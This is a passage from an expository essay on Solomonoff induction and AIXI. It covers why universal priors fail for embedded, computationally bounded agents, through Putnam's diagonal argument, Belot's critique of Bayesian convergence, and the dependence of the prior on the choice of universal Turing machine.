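# Limits of universal prior knowledge for embedded and bounded agents

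## What a universal prior is and what it promises

A prior is the set of weights that an agent gives to its hypotheses before it has seen any data. A universal prior gives positive weight to every hypothesis in a class meant to include everything computable. The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed a general method for predicting the next item in any sequence of observations. Marcus Hutter later extended it from prediction to action with an idealised agent called AIXI. Such a prior is attractive because an agent that has it learns to predict any world that follows a computable rule, even if it starts with no information about that particular world.

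The mathematics behind this is sound, but it describes an agent that has unlimited computing power and stands outside the world it studies. People, animals and machines are parts of their worlds and have limited time to think, and no prior can be fully generic for agents of that kind.

### Priors, hypotheses and updating

Suppose an agent is about to watch someone toss a coin that it thinks is either fair or two-headed. These two possibilities make up its hypothesis class. It thinks two-headed coins are rare, so its prior is 0.9 for the fair coin and 0.1 for the two-headed one.

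The coin lands heads. Using Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it assigned to heads (0.5 for the fair coin and 1 for the two-headed coin), then rescales the weights to sum to one. The fair coin's weight falls to about 0.82 and the two-headed coin's rises to 0.18. After five heads in a row, the weights are 0.22 and 0.78, and the agent gives the next toss an 89% chance of heads. A single tails would permanently reduce the two-headed coin's weight to zero.

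A hypothesis can be as small as this or as large as a complete account of reality. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) use "model", "environment" and "hypothesis" interchangeably for a rule that assigns probabilities to sequences of observations. They also concede that the Bayesian framework gives no rigorous general method for choosing the class of hypotheses or their weights. Our coin-watcher never listed a bent coin that lands heads 70% of the time, so it will never come to believe in one, however many tosses it sees.

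### The mixture and the price of ignorance

An agent does not have to settle on one hypothesis in order to predict, because it can average them. Write w(i) for the weight of hypothesis i, and μᵢ(x) for the probability that this hypothesis gives to a string of observations x. The Bayesian mixture ξ is

ξ(x) = Σᵢ w(i) · μᵢ(x)

In the coin example the mixture gives five heads in a row a probability of 0.9 × 1/32 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.128.

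No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term: ξ(x) ≥ w(i) · μᵢ(x) for every hypothesis and every string. This relation is called domination. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say that one distribution dominates another if its value on every string is at least some fixed positive fraction of the other's value. Here the fraction is w(i).

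Domination yields a guarantee once there is a way to score predictions. The usual choice is log loss: minus the logarithm (base 2, here) of the probability that a predictor gave to what then happened. A predictor that put 50% on the outcome loses one bit, and one that was certain and right loses nothing. Losses add up over a sequence to minus the log of the probability that the predictor gave to the sequence as a whole. Regret is the extra loss of one predictor over another. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, derives the mixture's regret against hypothesis i in two lines:

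regret = −log ξ(x) − (−log μᵢ(x)) = −log [ξ(x) / μᵢ(x)]

≤ −log [w(i) · μᵢ(x) / μᵢ(x)] = −log w(i)

So if a hypothesis has a starting weight of 2⁻²⁰, roughly one in a million, the mixture loses at most 20 bits more than that hypothesis, whether the agent makes a thousand predictions or a billion. For the two-headed coin, with its weight of 0.1, the limit is 3.32 bits. After five heads, the mixture has lost 2.96 bits and the two-headed hypothesis has lost none.

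The derivation assumes nothing about where the data came from, so the bound holds on every sequence, including those that no hypothesis in the class would produce. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, suggest thinking of the hypotheses as experts and the weights as trust. In this picture, each time an expert does a little better than the agent, the agent trusts it a little more, and the agent ends up copying a consistently better expert before losing more than the fixed amount.

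Convergence to the truth needs an extra assumption, which is that one of the hypotheses generates the data. The mixture's predictions then converge to the true probabilities with probability one. This result does not require the future to look like the past. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that it needs neither stationarity nor independent observations, which standard reinforcement learning (learning from reward by trial and error) often assumes.

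### A class that holds everything computable

The obvious remedy is a very long list of hypotheses. The Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealised computer with a head that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a finite table of rules. According to the widely accepted Church–Turing thesis, such machines can carry out any fixed procedure that a person could. A universal Turing machine can run any program, because it takes the description of another machine as input and imitates it. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the computable hypotheses cover essentially every environment that science has dealt with, since scientific models consist of exact rules. A machine with a source of random bits can also handle models that involve chance.

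There are infinitely many programs, so the agent cannot weight them all equally; equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Solomonoff's answer was to favour short programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal machine U:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

where ℓ(p) is the length of program p. One thousand 9s in a row have a low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. A typical random number of a thousand digits has no description much shorter than itself. The choice of machine changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two machines (a constant that turns out to matter a great deal for agents that act).

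The Solomonoff prior gives a hypothesis ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. This combines Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations with William of Ockham's advice to prefer the simple ones. By the regret bound, the mixture loses at most K(ν) bits to ν, so the loss from not knowing the world in advance is at most the length of its shortest description. For example, if the shortest program for a hypothesis is 20 bits long, its weight is 2⁻²⁰ and the mixture loses at most 20 bits to it.

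However, some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing more, and no algorithm can identify them all beforehand. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's who made Solomonoff's proposal rigorous, used a framework that includes these programs. Because a program can stop printing, the probabilities that the next bit is 0 and that it is 1 may sum to less than one. A function that allows for this is called a semimeasure. It satisfies ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x), while for an ordinary probability measure the two sides are equal.

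No one can compute the values exactly either, but one can approximate them by running many programs for many steps, adding up the contributions of those whose output so far matches x, and then running more programs for longer. The total rises towards the true value, but there is no way to tell from the calculation how far away it still is. A function that can be approximated from below in this way is called lower semicomputable.

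These concessions make it possible to define a class that contains a mixture of all its own members. The class of computable measures does not contain such a mixture, because a mixture of all computable measures is not itself computable. Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that no computable method can learn every computable pattern.

The same object has a second description, which Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes as

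M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output on U begins with x

If the universal machine is fed a program generated by coin flips, a particular program of length ℓ turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ), and M(x) is the probability that the output starts with x. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) notes that this definition and the weighted average agree up to constant factors. Many writers use "Solomonoff prior" for both M and the weights behind it. Strictly, M is the universal mixture, the average of all the hypotheses' predictions weighted by the universal prior.

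Solomonoff's convergence theorem says how fast an agent that predicts with M learns. Let μ be any computable measure, and let μ generate a sequence of bits. At each step, take the difference between the probability that M gives to a 0 and the probability that μ gives to it, and square that difference. Catt states the bound on the expected sum of these squares over an infinite run:

expected total squared error ≤ K(μ) · ln 2 / 2

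For a world whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the right-hand side is about 347. The expected number of times the agent's probabilities are off by 0.1 or more is then at most about 35,000, out of infinitely many predictions. For deterministic sequences, the number of wrong predictions is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's complexity. No algorithm can compute M, so its defenders tend to call it a gold standard and look for approximations.

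### From prediction to action

A predictor only watches. An agent also acts, and its actions change what it sees next. In Hutter's setting the agent and its environment take turns: at step k the agent sends out an action aₖ, and the environment returns an observation oₖ and a numerical reward rₖ. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected reward under a universal mixture over environments. The formula, with the range of each operation in round brackets after it, is

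aₖ := arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

where q ranges over all programs with U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

It is easiest to read from the right.

- Each program q is a candidate world. It takes in the whole series of actions and returns a series of observations and rewards. A program counts only if it reproduces everything that has happened so far together with one imagined continuation, and it then contributes 2^(−ℓ(q)). The sum over q is therefore the prior weight of that whole course of events.
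- The square bracket holds the total reward from the present step k to the final step m.
- The sum over oₘrₘ runs through everything the world might return at the last step, each possibility counting in proportion to its weight. The "max" before it supposes that the agent will choose its best action at that point.
- The dots repeat this pair, a sum over responses and a choice of the best action, for every step back to the present.
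- "Arg max" picks out the action that achieves the maximum, and AIXI takes it.

AIXI plans by considering every possible future in every computable world, giving simpler worlds more weight. It will sometimes take an action just to learn what happens, because that information can raise its reward later.

Sources disagree about how much of Solomonoff's guarantee carries over to action. Catt writes that AIXI will eventually act as well as the best agent in any environment of its class for which a best agent exists. Leike and Hutter contradict this, citing a proof by Laurent Orseau that AIXI does not become optimal in all computable environments, even in the long run. Their account is more careful. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but in general it does not learn the value of actions it doesn't take. If it starts out wrongly expecting an action to turn out badly, it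 may never gather the evidence that would correct the error.

### What "universal" means

Sterkenburg distinguishes two senses in which a predictor can be universal. It is universally reliable if it converges to the right probabilities whenever the data come from a computable source. It is universally optimal if it does about as well as any computable predictor would, whatever the source. Reliability assumes that nature is computable, which is hard to see how anyone would check, while optimality assumes only that every rival method is an algorithm. Demski and Garrabrant prefer to understand AIXI's predictions in terms of optimality.

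Either claim would be remarkable, because it goes against the usual view in both philosophy and machine learning. Most Bayesians hold that a prior expresses assumptions that suit some circumstances and fail in others, and that nothing can justify those assumptions absolutely. The "no free lunch" results in machine learning support roughly the same view. Rathmanner and Hutter nevertheless think that Solomonoff has arguably solved the problem of formalising optimal induction. Sterkenburg disagrees, because he thinks a universal method should be usable and nobody can compute any of the universal candidates.

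The strongest form of the promise is that an agent with a universal prior will succeed in every computable world without knowing which one it is in. Theorists have proved a precise version of this for prediction, but the proof assumes that the predictor can do things no computer inside any of those worlds could do.

### An agent inside its world

Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to show what this assumption hides. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game. AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei.

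Emmy is an agent who lives inside the world she acts on. No clear boundary separates her from the rest of the world, and her own choices are facts about it. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot store a detailed model of it. A complete model would have to include a complete model of Emmy, which would already be as big as she is. She is also made of the same material as everything around her, so the world can alter her, and she can alter herself.

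Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning she is part of the world she models, smaller than that world and made of the same stuff. A bounded agent has limited time and memory for computing. The two properties usually occur together, but they are distinct. If Alexei, who is not part of the world he models, had a slow brain, he would be bounded without being embedded. Wyeth and Hutter discuss versions of AIXI that have unlimited computing power and can reason about worlds containing agents like themselves.

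Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI gets its results by being much bigger than the world it learns about, so it cannot show what good reasoning would be for an agent much smaller than its world. They are happy to study models that nobody could run, so the gap between Alexei and Emmy is not an engineering problem that a good approximation to what Alexei does would solve.

The assumption most directly in question is realizability, which says that the true world is one of the agent's hypotheses. Game theorists use the term "grain of truth" for positive prior weight on how the world really behaves, including the other agents in it. Realizability fails for the coin-watcher when the coin is bent and lands heads 70% of the time. After the first tails, the coin-watcher puts all its weight on "fair" and predicts 50% forever. Its predictions stay wrong even though its regret against the fair-coin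 hypothesis stays tiny.

A universal prior can have this problem too. It includes every computable environment, but AIXI is not computable. Wyeth and Hutter observe that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its hypothesis class, so a history that includes AIXI's own actions comes from a process outside that class. Any embedded agent risks the same gap. Meulemans and colleagues want agents to predict their own actions along with everything else, and they therefore regard securing a grain of truth as a central and difficult part of the design.

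Four limits keep Emmy from having what a universal prior promises. Her prior is fallible. It can assign high probability to the wrong hypotheses, and experience will not always correct it. Her models are partial, because a mind smaller than the world can describe only some of the world's features. Her beliefs start from a subjective viewpoint, that of her own observations and actions, and she cannot work out where she is in the world from an outside description of it. Finally, generic properties, which hold in nearly every possible world, give her little information about which one she lives in.

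## Why no computable method can learn every computable pattern

Emmy's prior would be fallible even if she had as much time and memory as she wanted, as long as a computer program could do everything she did. Hilary Putnam showed this in 1963 with an argument against Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who was trying to build an inductive logic, a set of formal rules for how strongly any body of evidence confirms any prediction. According to *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018), Putnam treated such a logic as a design for a "universal learning machine". He argued that no such machine could exist.

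Putnam wanted a learning machine to meet two requirements, but no machine can meet both. First, it should learn every computable pattern, meaning that if the data follow a computable rule, the probability the machine gives to the correct next observation should eventually rise above 50% and stay there. Second, the machine should itself be computable, because otherwise nobody could follow it as a method.

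### Building the sequence that a predictor cannot learn

Given any program that reads the bits so far and prints, as a fraction, the probability that the next bit is 1, we can build an infinite sequence of bits. We choose each bit by running the program on the bits already chosen, starting with none. If the program gives 1 a probability above 1/2, the next bit is 0; otherwise it is 1.

The resulting sequence is computable because these instructions are a program for it. Yet the predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2, so it incurs at least one bit of log loss at every step. A predictor that follows the instructions incurs no loss, so the first predictor's regret grows without limit.

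Laplace's rule is a simple predictor to try this on. After k ones in n bits, it assigns probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) to the next bit being 1.

| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Next bit | Probability given to that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

The sequence is 101010…, which has an obvious pattern. Laplace's rule never does better than guessing on it, and gives the first six bits a joint probability of 1/140, a loss of about 7.1 bits.

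Adding the missing hypothesis only changes which sequence defeats the predictor. Suppose a mixture gives half its weight to "alternate, starting with 1" and half to Laplace's rule. It learns the alternating sequence quickly, but it gives a 75% probability to an opening 1, so the sequence that defeats it opens with 0. That 0 rules out the alternation hypothesis and leaves only Laplace's rule. The full sequence is 01101010…, in which the alternating sequence begins at the third digit.

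It is also impossible to fix every blind spot in advance by listing all the computable sequences, because no program can generate the complete list. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* gives the standard proof. Suppose a program could print any bit of any sequence on such a list. Then another program could print the opposite of the first bit of the first sequence, the opposite of the second bit of the second, and so on. It would produce a computable sequence that differs from every one on the list. People call this a diagonal argument because, if the sequences are written as the rows of a table, the flipped bits lie along its diagonal.

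The sequence that defeats a predictor isn't exotic. Its program is the predictor plus a line or two, so its Kolmogorov complexity is at most slightly greater than the predictor's, and each new bit costs one run of the predictor. A world therefore needs to be only a little bigger than Emmy to contain a process that behaves like this, and hers is much bigger. (An opponent with a copy of her program could do it on purpose, which matters for agents that predict one another.)

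Carnap replied that he would consider only laws "of finite span", in which each observation depends on a fixed number of the ones just before it. Putnam had used the example of a law that objects at prime-numbered positions are red. He claimed that existing scientific methods could establish this law, so a proper reconstruction of those methods must be able to as well. Carnap thought no physicist would take such a law seriously. With his restriction, a computable predictor can learn every deterministic law of finite span. But the predictor is no longer universal, because a computable sequence outside the restricted class defeats it.

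Putnam also thought that scientists already had a better method. They propose hypotheses over time and accept the earliest proposal that still fits the data. This method will come to accept any true computable hypothesis, provided that somebody proposes it. Sterkenburg argues that this proviso undermines Putnam's claim. If a program generates the proposals, the procedure is computable and therefore fails on some computable sequence. If the source of proposals is left open, Putnam has described only a framework for methods, and a Bayesian can leave the list of hypotheses open too.

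### Solomonoff and Levin's way round

Solomonoff's mixture learns every computable pattern, so it cannot be computable. His defenders can still hope that it is close enough to computable to count as a method. They want a class of mathematical objects that computers can at least approximate, and for which no diagonal argument can construct an object outside the class.

Ordinary functions on whole numbers show how such a class is possible. Suppose a program could list every computable function that always returns an answer as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Then g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would be computable and always return an answer, yet differ from every function on the list, which is a contradiction. If the list also includes programs that sometimes run forever, the program for g is on it too, say as number 57. Any answer g(57) returned would have to equal g(57) + 1, so the program never finishes on input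 57, and there is no contradiction.

Levin's class of lower semicomputable semimeasures applies the same idea to probabilities. It includes programs that may stop printing, which allows it to contain a mixture of all its members. Both of Putnam's demands then appear to hold in a weaker form, because the mixture learns everything in the class and is itself a member.

Sterkenburg finds the flaw in the step from M(x), the probability of a whole string x, to a prediction. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is the ratio M(x1)/M(x). A computer can approach both numbers from below, but the ratio rises when the estimate of M(x1) rises and falls when the estimate of M(x) rises, so the estimated prediction can be too high or too low.

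He proves by a second diagonal argument that a cleverer calculation wouldn't help. He starts by supposing that a program could approach the mixture's predictions from below.

1. A sequence consisting only of 1s is computable, so after enough 1s the mixture must give another 1 a probability above 50%.
2. The program can find a run of this length. It tries longer and longer runs for more and more steps until one of its estimates passes 50%, and because the estimates never overshoot, the true value must be above 50% as well.
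3. Write down that run and put a 0 after it.
4. Start a new run of 1s. The sequence so far followed by nothing but 1s is also computable, so the search will succeed again. Write another 0, and repeat forever.

The finished sequence is computable, but it contains infinitely many 0s at places where the mixture predicted a 1. The mixture would therefore fail to converge on a computable sequence, which contradicts Solomonoff's theorem, so the supposed program cannot exist. Leike and Hutter first proved the result in 2015 with a longer proof. This shorter proof is close to Putnam's original argument, which required only that one could compute how many more confirming observations would push a probability above 50%.

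The mixture still has a weaker property called limit computability. A program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the mixture's prediction, but a new estimate may be worse than the one before. Widening the class again to all limit-computable predictors makes Putnam's original proof apply again. The proof now uses a machine that has the answers to the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. According to Sterkenburg, the two proofs together rule out every higher level of the same hierarchy.

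He also argues that anyone using the mixture must at some point stop calculating and make a prediction. If a computable rule says when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and fails on Putnam's first sequence. If no computable rule does, no one could have used the mixture in the first place. This seems to rule out calling the mixture a method.

### The mixture as an ideal

Solomonoff, by contrast, wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". Nobody reasons perfectly, but an account of perfect reasoning can still guide people, and programs can approximate the mixture. On this view, Putnam's argument shows a limit on how close anyone can come to the standard, but the standard is still worth pursuing.

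Sterkenburg doubts that the ideal gives much guidance. Every computable prediction method, even Laplace's rule, counts as an approximation to the mixture for a suitable choice of universal machine and cut-off for the calculation. Every approximation is also computable at any finite stage, so it fails on some computable sequence and lacks the one property that made the mixture special. He thinks only the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible survives, and he wonders whether so much mathematics was needed to reach it.

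Sterkenburg reports that in 2023 the philosopher Sven Neth posed a dilemma for supporters of Solomonoff's approach, based on their replies to two standard objections. The first objection is that the mixture depends on the choice of universal machine. Supporters reply that different universal mixtures converge on the same predictions when the data come from a computable source. The second objection is that no universal mixture can be computed, and supporters reply that an approximation can be used instead. Neth argues that the second reply undermines the first, because different approximations need not converge.

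The two small predictors above show this. On the sequence 101010…, the patched version assigns the correct next bit a probability above 99% after six bits. Laplace's rule stays near 50% however long the sequence runs, so the two predictors' probabilities never converge.

Everything a physical reasoner says and does fits the approximation she uses, and nothing about her determines which uncomputable prior it approximates. So if a supporter says that her real prior is the uncomputable one, and that she uses the approximation only to work out what it implies, it is hard to see what would make this true.

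A computable mixture still satisfies the regret bound for each hypothesis it contains. Including more hypotheses therefore extends this guarantee to more possible worlds, but someone still has to choose which hypotheses to include.

### Worlds that no program generates

So far we have assumed that the data come from a computable source. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked in 1985 that nature, as far as he knew, was not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians". If he is right to leave this open, the true source might lie outside even the class of all computable sources.

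In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) imagines aliens who contact Earth and say that some laws of physics are not computable. They sell sealed black boxes that solve the halting problem at one query an hour, and they provide a free sample. Scientists test it in every way they can think of and find no mistakes, and many people are ready to buy. But the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud has a universal prior over computable worlds, so it assigns zero probability to such a box existing and attributes the sample's perfect record to chance.

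People in that position would not keep their probability at zero forever, so Dai concludes that the prior leaves out part of what we mean by induction. A prior based on a stronger kind of computer, one that can solve the ordinary halting problem, has the same flaw, because that computer can't solve its own halting problem. Dai had earlier proposed measuring complexity by the shortest description in formal set theory, but a device that decided the truth of every set-theoretic statement would have no finite description in that theory and would get zero probability.

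*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* gives a version of the argument without aliens. For any probability distribution over whole numbers, there is a smallest number to which it gives less than some chosen, extremely small probability. That description of the number is short, so a prior that favours short descriptions should give the number a higher probability, but by construction the distribution does not. One objection in the discussion below the post is that nobody could use the description to compute the number, so Solomonoff's measure is right to ignore it. The argument works only if an uncomputable description should count, which is the point in dispute. The story about the boxes seems more persuasive because the evidence in it keeps accumulating.

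Supporters reasonably reply that the universal mixture can predict well without containing the truth, because its regret bound holds on every sequence. The scientists' method of predicting the box's answers is presumably computable, so the mixture includes it and can lose at most a fixed number of bits more than they do. Hans Reichenbach similarly defended induction by arguing that it may not succeed, but will if any method can.

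The AI in Dai's story would soon predict the box's answers very well, even though it had no hypothesis on which the box was genuine. Suppose the scientists number all programs and ask about the first million in order, which would take 114 years. All million answers can be computed from the number of these programs that halt. If exactly 400,000 halt, one can run all million side by side until 400,000 have stopped, and the rest never will. That number takes 20 bits, and the program that uses it has some short length c, so 20 + c bits are enough to reproduce the whole list. The mixture therefore gives the list a probability of at least 2^(−(20 + c)), and its total loss is at most 20 + c bits. It loses at least one bit whenever it gives the right answer a probability of 50% or less, so that can happen at most 20 + c times in a million.

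This reply applies only to predictions along the sequence that actually arrives, not to what would have happened after actions the agent didn't take, such as buying a box. The fixed number of bits may also be enormous if the rival predictor is a scientist with a lifetime of knowledge. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* does not settle whether an AI built to approximate the mixture would do as well as any other agent we might build, given that it would lack what we consider correct beliefs.

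The bigger difficulty is that only a reasoner like Alexei can use this reply. The mixture matches every computable rival because it is not computable. In the example with the million programs, it in effect waits until every program that will ever halt has halted, and no computable procedure can tell when that has happened. Emmy has to use a computable method, and for any such method there is a computable sequence on which another computable reasoner will beat it by an unlimited margin.

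### A learner that cannot doubt its own success

Gordon Belot argued in 2013 that a Bayesian cannot admit that her methods could fail, though that would be a sensible response to these results. Zaffora Blando's *Pride and Probability* reconstructs his argument. Suppose that an agent asks a yes-or-no question about an infinite sequence of bits. A theorem that Paul Lévy published in 1937 implies that the agent's probability for "yes" will converge to 1 if the answer is yes and to 0 if it is no, except on a set of sequences to which the agent itself gives probability zero. So before seeing any data, the agent is certain that it will reach the truth. Belot calls this certainty "orgulity", an old word for pride.

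He thinks the pride is misplaced because failure is typical on some questions. "Typical" here has a topological meaning, which a game can help explain. Two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns adding as many bits as they like. A set is called meagre if the second player can keep the finished sequence out of it, whatever the first player does. In the topological sense, nearly every sequence lies outside a meagre set.

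Consider an agent that gives half its weight to a fair coin and half to a faulty one. Before each toss, the faulty coin has a 50% chance of jamming, after which it shows only 0s. The agent wants to know whether the sequence will be all 0s from some point on. Working through Bayes' rule, any 1 brings its probability for "yes" down to a third or less. A run of 0s that is one longer than everything before it takes the probability back above a half. So on the sequence

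1 00 1 00000 1 00000000000 1 …

the agent changes its mind forever. The true answer is no, and the agent never settles on it.

In the game, the second player can force this to happen by adding a 1 and then a long enough run of 0s on every turn. The set of sequences on which the agent succeeds is therefore meagre, although the agent is certain that the true sequence belongs to it. Belot proves the same for every prior that is "open-minded" about such a question, meaning that after any data, some further data would bring the probability of "yes" to at least a half and other further data would bring it below a half. The method resembles Putnam's, since both involve repeatedly choosing data that upset the learner's current opinion.

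Belot's charge that Bayesians are arrogant relies on a notion of typicality that is open to question. An agent that is sure a coin is fair is certain that the share of 1s will approach one half. Zaffora Blando points out that the sequences for which this holds also form a meagre set, because the second player can keep spoiling the average with long runs of 0s. Yet few people would call it arrogant to believe the law of large numbers. Simon Huttegger objected in 2015 that topology is a theory of closeness and probability a theory of rational belief, so probability need not follow topology. These points considerably weaken Belot's charge, but they don't answer the plainer complaint that the agent gives no weight at all to its own failure.

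In 2016, Adam Elga answered by changing the rules of probability. The standard rules include countable additivity, which says that the probability that one of infinitely many exclusive possibilities happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Elga suggested requiring this only for finitely many possibilities, which allows for doubt. For example, an agent could give a 50% chance to seeing 0s forever and a 50% chance to a 1 turning up some day, with each particular day getting probability zero. However many 0s it sees, both chances stay at 50%. If the 0s do go on forever, it will never learn that they do, and it gave this outcome a 50% chance. Such an agent can be modest, but it gives up Lévy's guarantee and has to accept that infinitely many days with probability zero each have a 50% chance together.

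Zaffora Blando keeps the standard rules and works out which questions cause the problem. Some cause none. Suppose an agent is estimating a temperature, each new bit adds a binary digit, and the agent's prior gives positive probability to every finite string. After enough bits, the temperatures still possible all lie within a thousandth of a degree of one another. The agent's estimate is an average of them, so it is at least that close to the true value. More bits narrow the range further, so the estimate converges on every sequence. She finds several wider classes of question on which success is typical in both senses. But every sufficiently complex class contains questions on which topologically typical sequences lead to failure. She also notes that no prior can be open-minded in Belot's sense about everything.

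A Bayesian learner that has to be computable has a different problem, underconfidence. Belot shows that if some computable learner can learn to predict every pattern in a class, then some computable Bayesian learner can too. But in general this learner cannot become highly confident in its predictions, however much data it sees, even when they are all correct. It also cannot always build everything it knows about the problem into its prior.

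## How the choice of description language can mislead an agent for good

Suppose Emmy somehow got round Putnam's argument and had a universal prior. She would still have to choose the universal Turing machine on which to measure program length. A universal machine works like a programming language, and a rule that takes one line in one language may take a page in another, so the choice of language affects which worlds the Solomonoff prior gives the most weight. A poor choice does limited harm to an agent that only predicts, but an agent that acts may never recover from it.

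### What a constant costs a predictor

The invariance theorem limits how much two languages can disagree. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

This is because U can imitate V once it has read a translator, a fixed program that makes it treat whatever comes next as a program for V. Put the translator in front of the shortest V-program for x, and the result is a U-program for x. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, writes this as

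K_U(x) ≤ K_U(V) + K_V(x)

where K_U(V) is the length of the shortest translator. The same holds with the machines swapped, and c is the length of the longer translator.

Suppose both translators are 100 bits long. A world with a 20-bit program on V may need 120 bits on U, so its prior weight may drop from about one in a million to about one in 10³⁶. Under log loss, this factor of 2¹⁰⁰ adds only 100 bits to the regret bound, so the mixture on U loses at most 120 bits more than the true hypothesis, instead of 20. A predictor would lose the same extra 100 bits by putting 50% on each of 100 outcomes that it could have predicted with certainty. Over a million predictions, this averages 0.0001 bits each. Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error rises by 100 · ln 2 / 2, or about 35.

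So the constant hardly matters in the long run if we choose the machines before the data. Sterkenburg points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee this if we choose the machines afterwards. Given a particular sequence, we can pick two machines so that its complexities under them differ by as much as we like.

Müller gives the example of a string s that records a million coin tosses. An ordinary universal machine, U_nice, almost certainly has no program for s that is much shorter than s, so it gives s a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine, U_bad, prints s when its program is "0", and when the program starts with "1", it runs the rest of the program on U_nice. U_bad is also universal, because it can run any U_nice program with one extra bit added at the start, but it gives s a probability of at least one half.

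Everyone who makes predictions is in this position, since they have only a finite history. If the constant is 100 bits and Emmy has made 100 yes-or-no observations, the theorem doesn't guarantee that her predictions will be any better than guessing.

The theorem also assumes that she uses the mixture itself, when she can at best use an approximation. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, measure the quality of an approximation by η, the extra log loss it is expected to run up over the whole sequence if the mixture generates the data. They then test it on worlds drawn from another machine's prior. The extra squared error is at most of the order of

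c + 4^c · η

If the predictions are exact, η is zero and only c remains. But when c = 100, 4^c is about 10⁶⁰, so the approximation would have to be accurate to about 10⁻⁶⁰ of a bit for the guarantee to be very useful.

That formula is only an upper limit on an average, but Li and Teng also show how an approximation can fail badly in a single world. Suppose the mixture gives a string a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and an approximation replaces the next N predictions after that string with 50–50 guesses. Because the string is so improbable under the mixture, this adds at most N · 2⁻¹⁰⁰ bits to η. An approximation that is accurate to a millionth of a bit can therefore include about 10²⁴ such guesses, and it makes all of them in a world that produces the string. (Li and Teng drafted their proofs with AI tools and then checked them, but this construction is simple enough to verify by hand.) This kind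 of failure can occur in a world that is simple on one machine and improbable on another.

### The search for a natural machine

Most people would say that U_bad is rigged, because somebody has built a million coin tosses into it. If there were a principled way to exclude such machines, the choice of language might no longer be a problem. *Law without law* (2017) describes the usual practice in algorithmic information theory as treating the invariance theorem as permission to fix any universal machine and define everything in terms of it, but Müller wanted something better.

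Müller started from the observation that unnatural machines seem hard to imitate. Feeding U_bad a single "1" makes it behave like U_nice from then on, but making U_nice behave like U_bad requires a translator that contains all of s. He then imagined feeding random bits to a universal machine, which turns it into one universal machine after another. If this random walk eventually spent a fixed share of its time at each machine, those shares would measure how natural the machines are. U_nice would get a large share and U_bad almost none.

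Unfortunately, no such pattern exists. Müller constructs a machine that reads its input in blocks of one bit, two bits, three bits and so on. If a block consists only of 0s, the machine turns into some fixed universal machine. Otherwise it goes on to the next block, and by then it has become a slightly different machine from the one it was. The chance of escape is 1/2 at the first block, 1/4 at the second and 1/8 at the third, so the chance of never escaping is

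1/2 · 3/4 · 7/8 · 15/16 · … ≈ 0.29

The walk can therefore wander off forever through machines that it never visits twice, and its long-run share at every machine is zero.

Some smaller sets of machines do have stable shares, such as a set whose members all reset to a fixed machine whenever a particular string appears in the input. But someone has to choose the string and the fixed machine, and that choice is arbitrary too.

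Müller thinks the failure is general, for a reason that has little to do with random walks. Suppose a criterion favours one set of machines, and we then rename their outputs using a computable list of swaps, so that every machine prints "0110" where it used to print "111", for example. The renamed machines imitate one another exactly as easily as the originals did, so the criterion must favour them too. The strings are only names for things in the world, and we cannot work out from mathematics alone which things deserve short names.

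Leike and Hutter consider the more modest rule of accepting only machines with short translators to and from a reference machine. They admit that this just moves the problem to the choice of reference machine.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) nevertheless describes the Solomonoff prior as "not an arbitrary choice" and says that it follows from first principles in algorithmic information theory. This claim can be defended for the formula 2^(−K), but K depends on the choice of universal machine, and the principles don't determine which machine to use.

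One could use a language that looks sensible to us, such as a common programming language. This would probably work quite well. People developed their languages, including the formal ones, while dealing with this world, so those languages very likely describe it fairly briefly. But choosing such a language puts human knowledge of the world into a prior that was supposed to contain none.

### Does the prior justify Occam's razor?

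Supporters often say that Solomonoff's theory gives a firm basis for Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of a research programme seeking a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, treats the Solomonoff prior as the way to formalise the razor and says that no agent can build sophisticated models without it.

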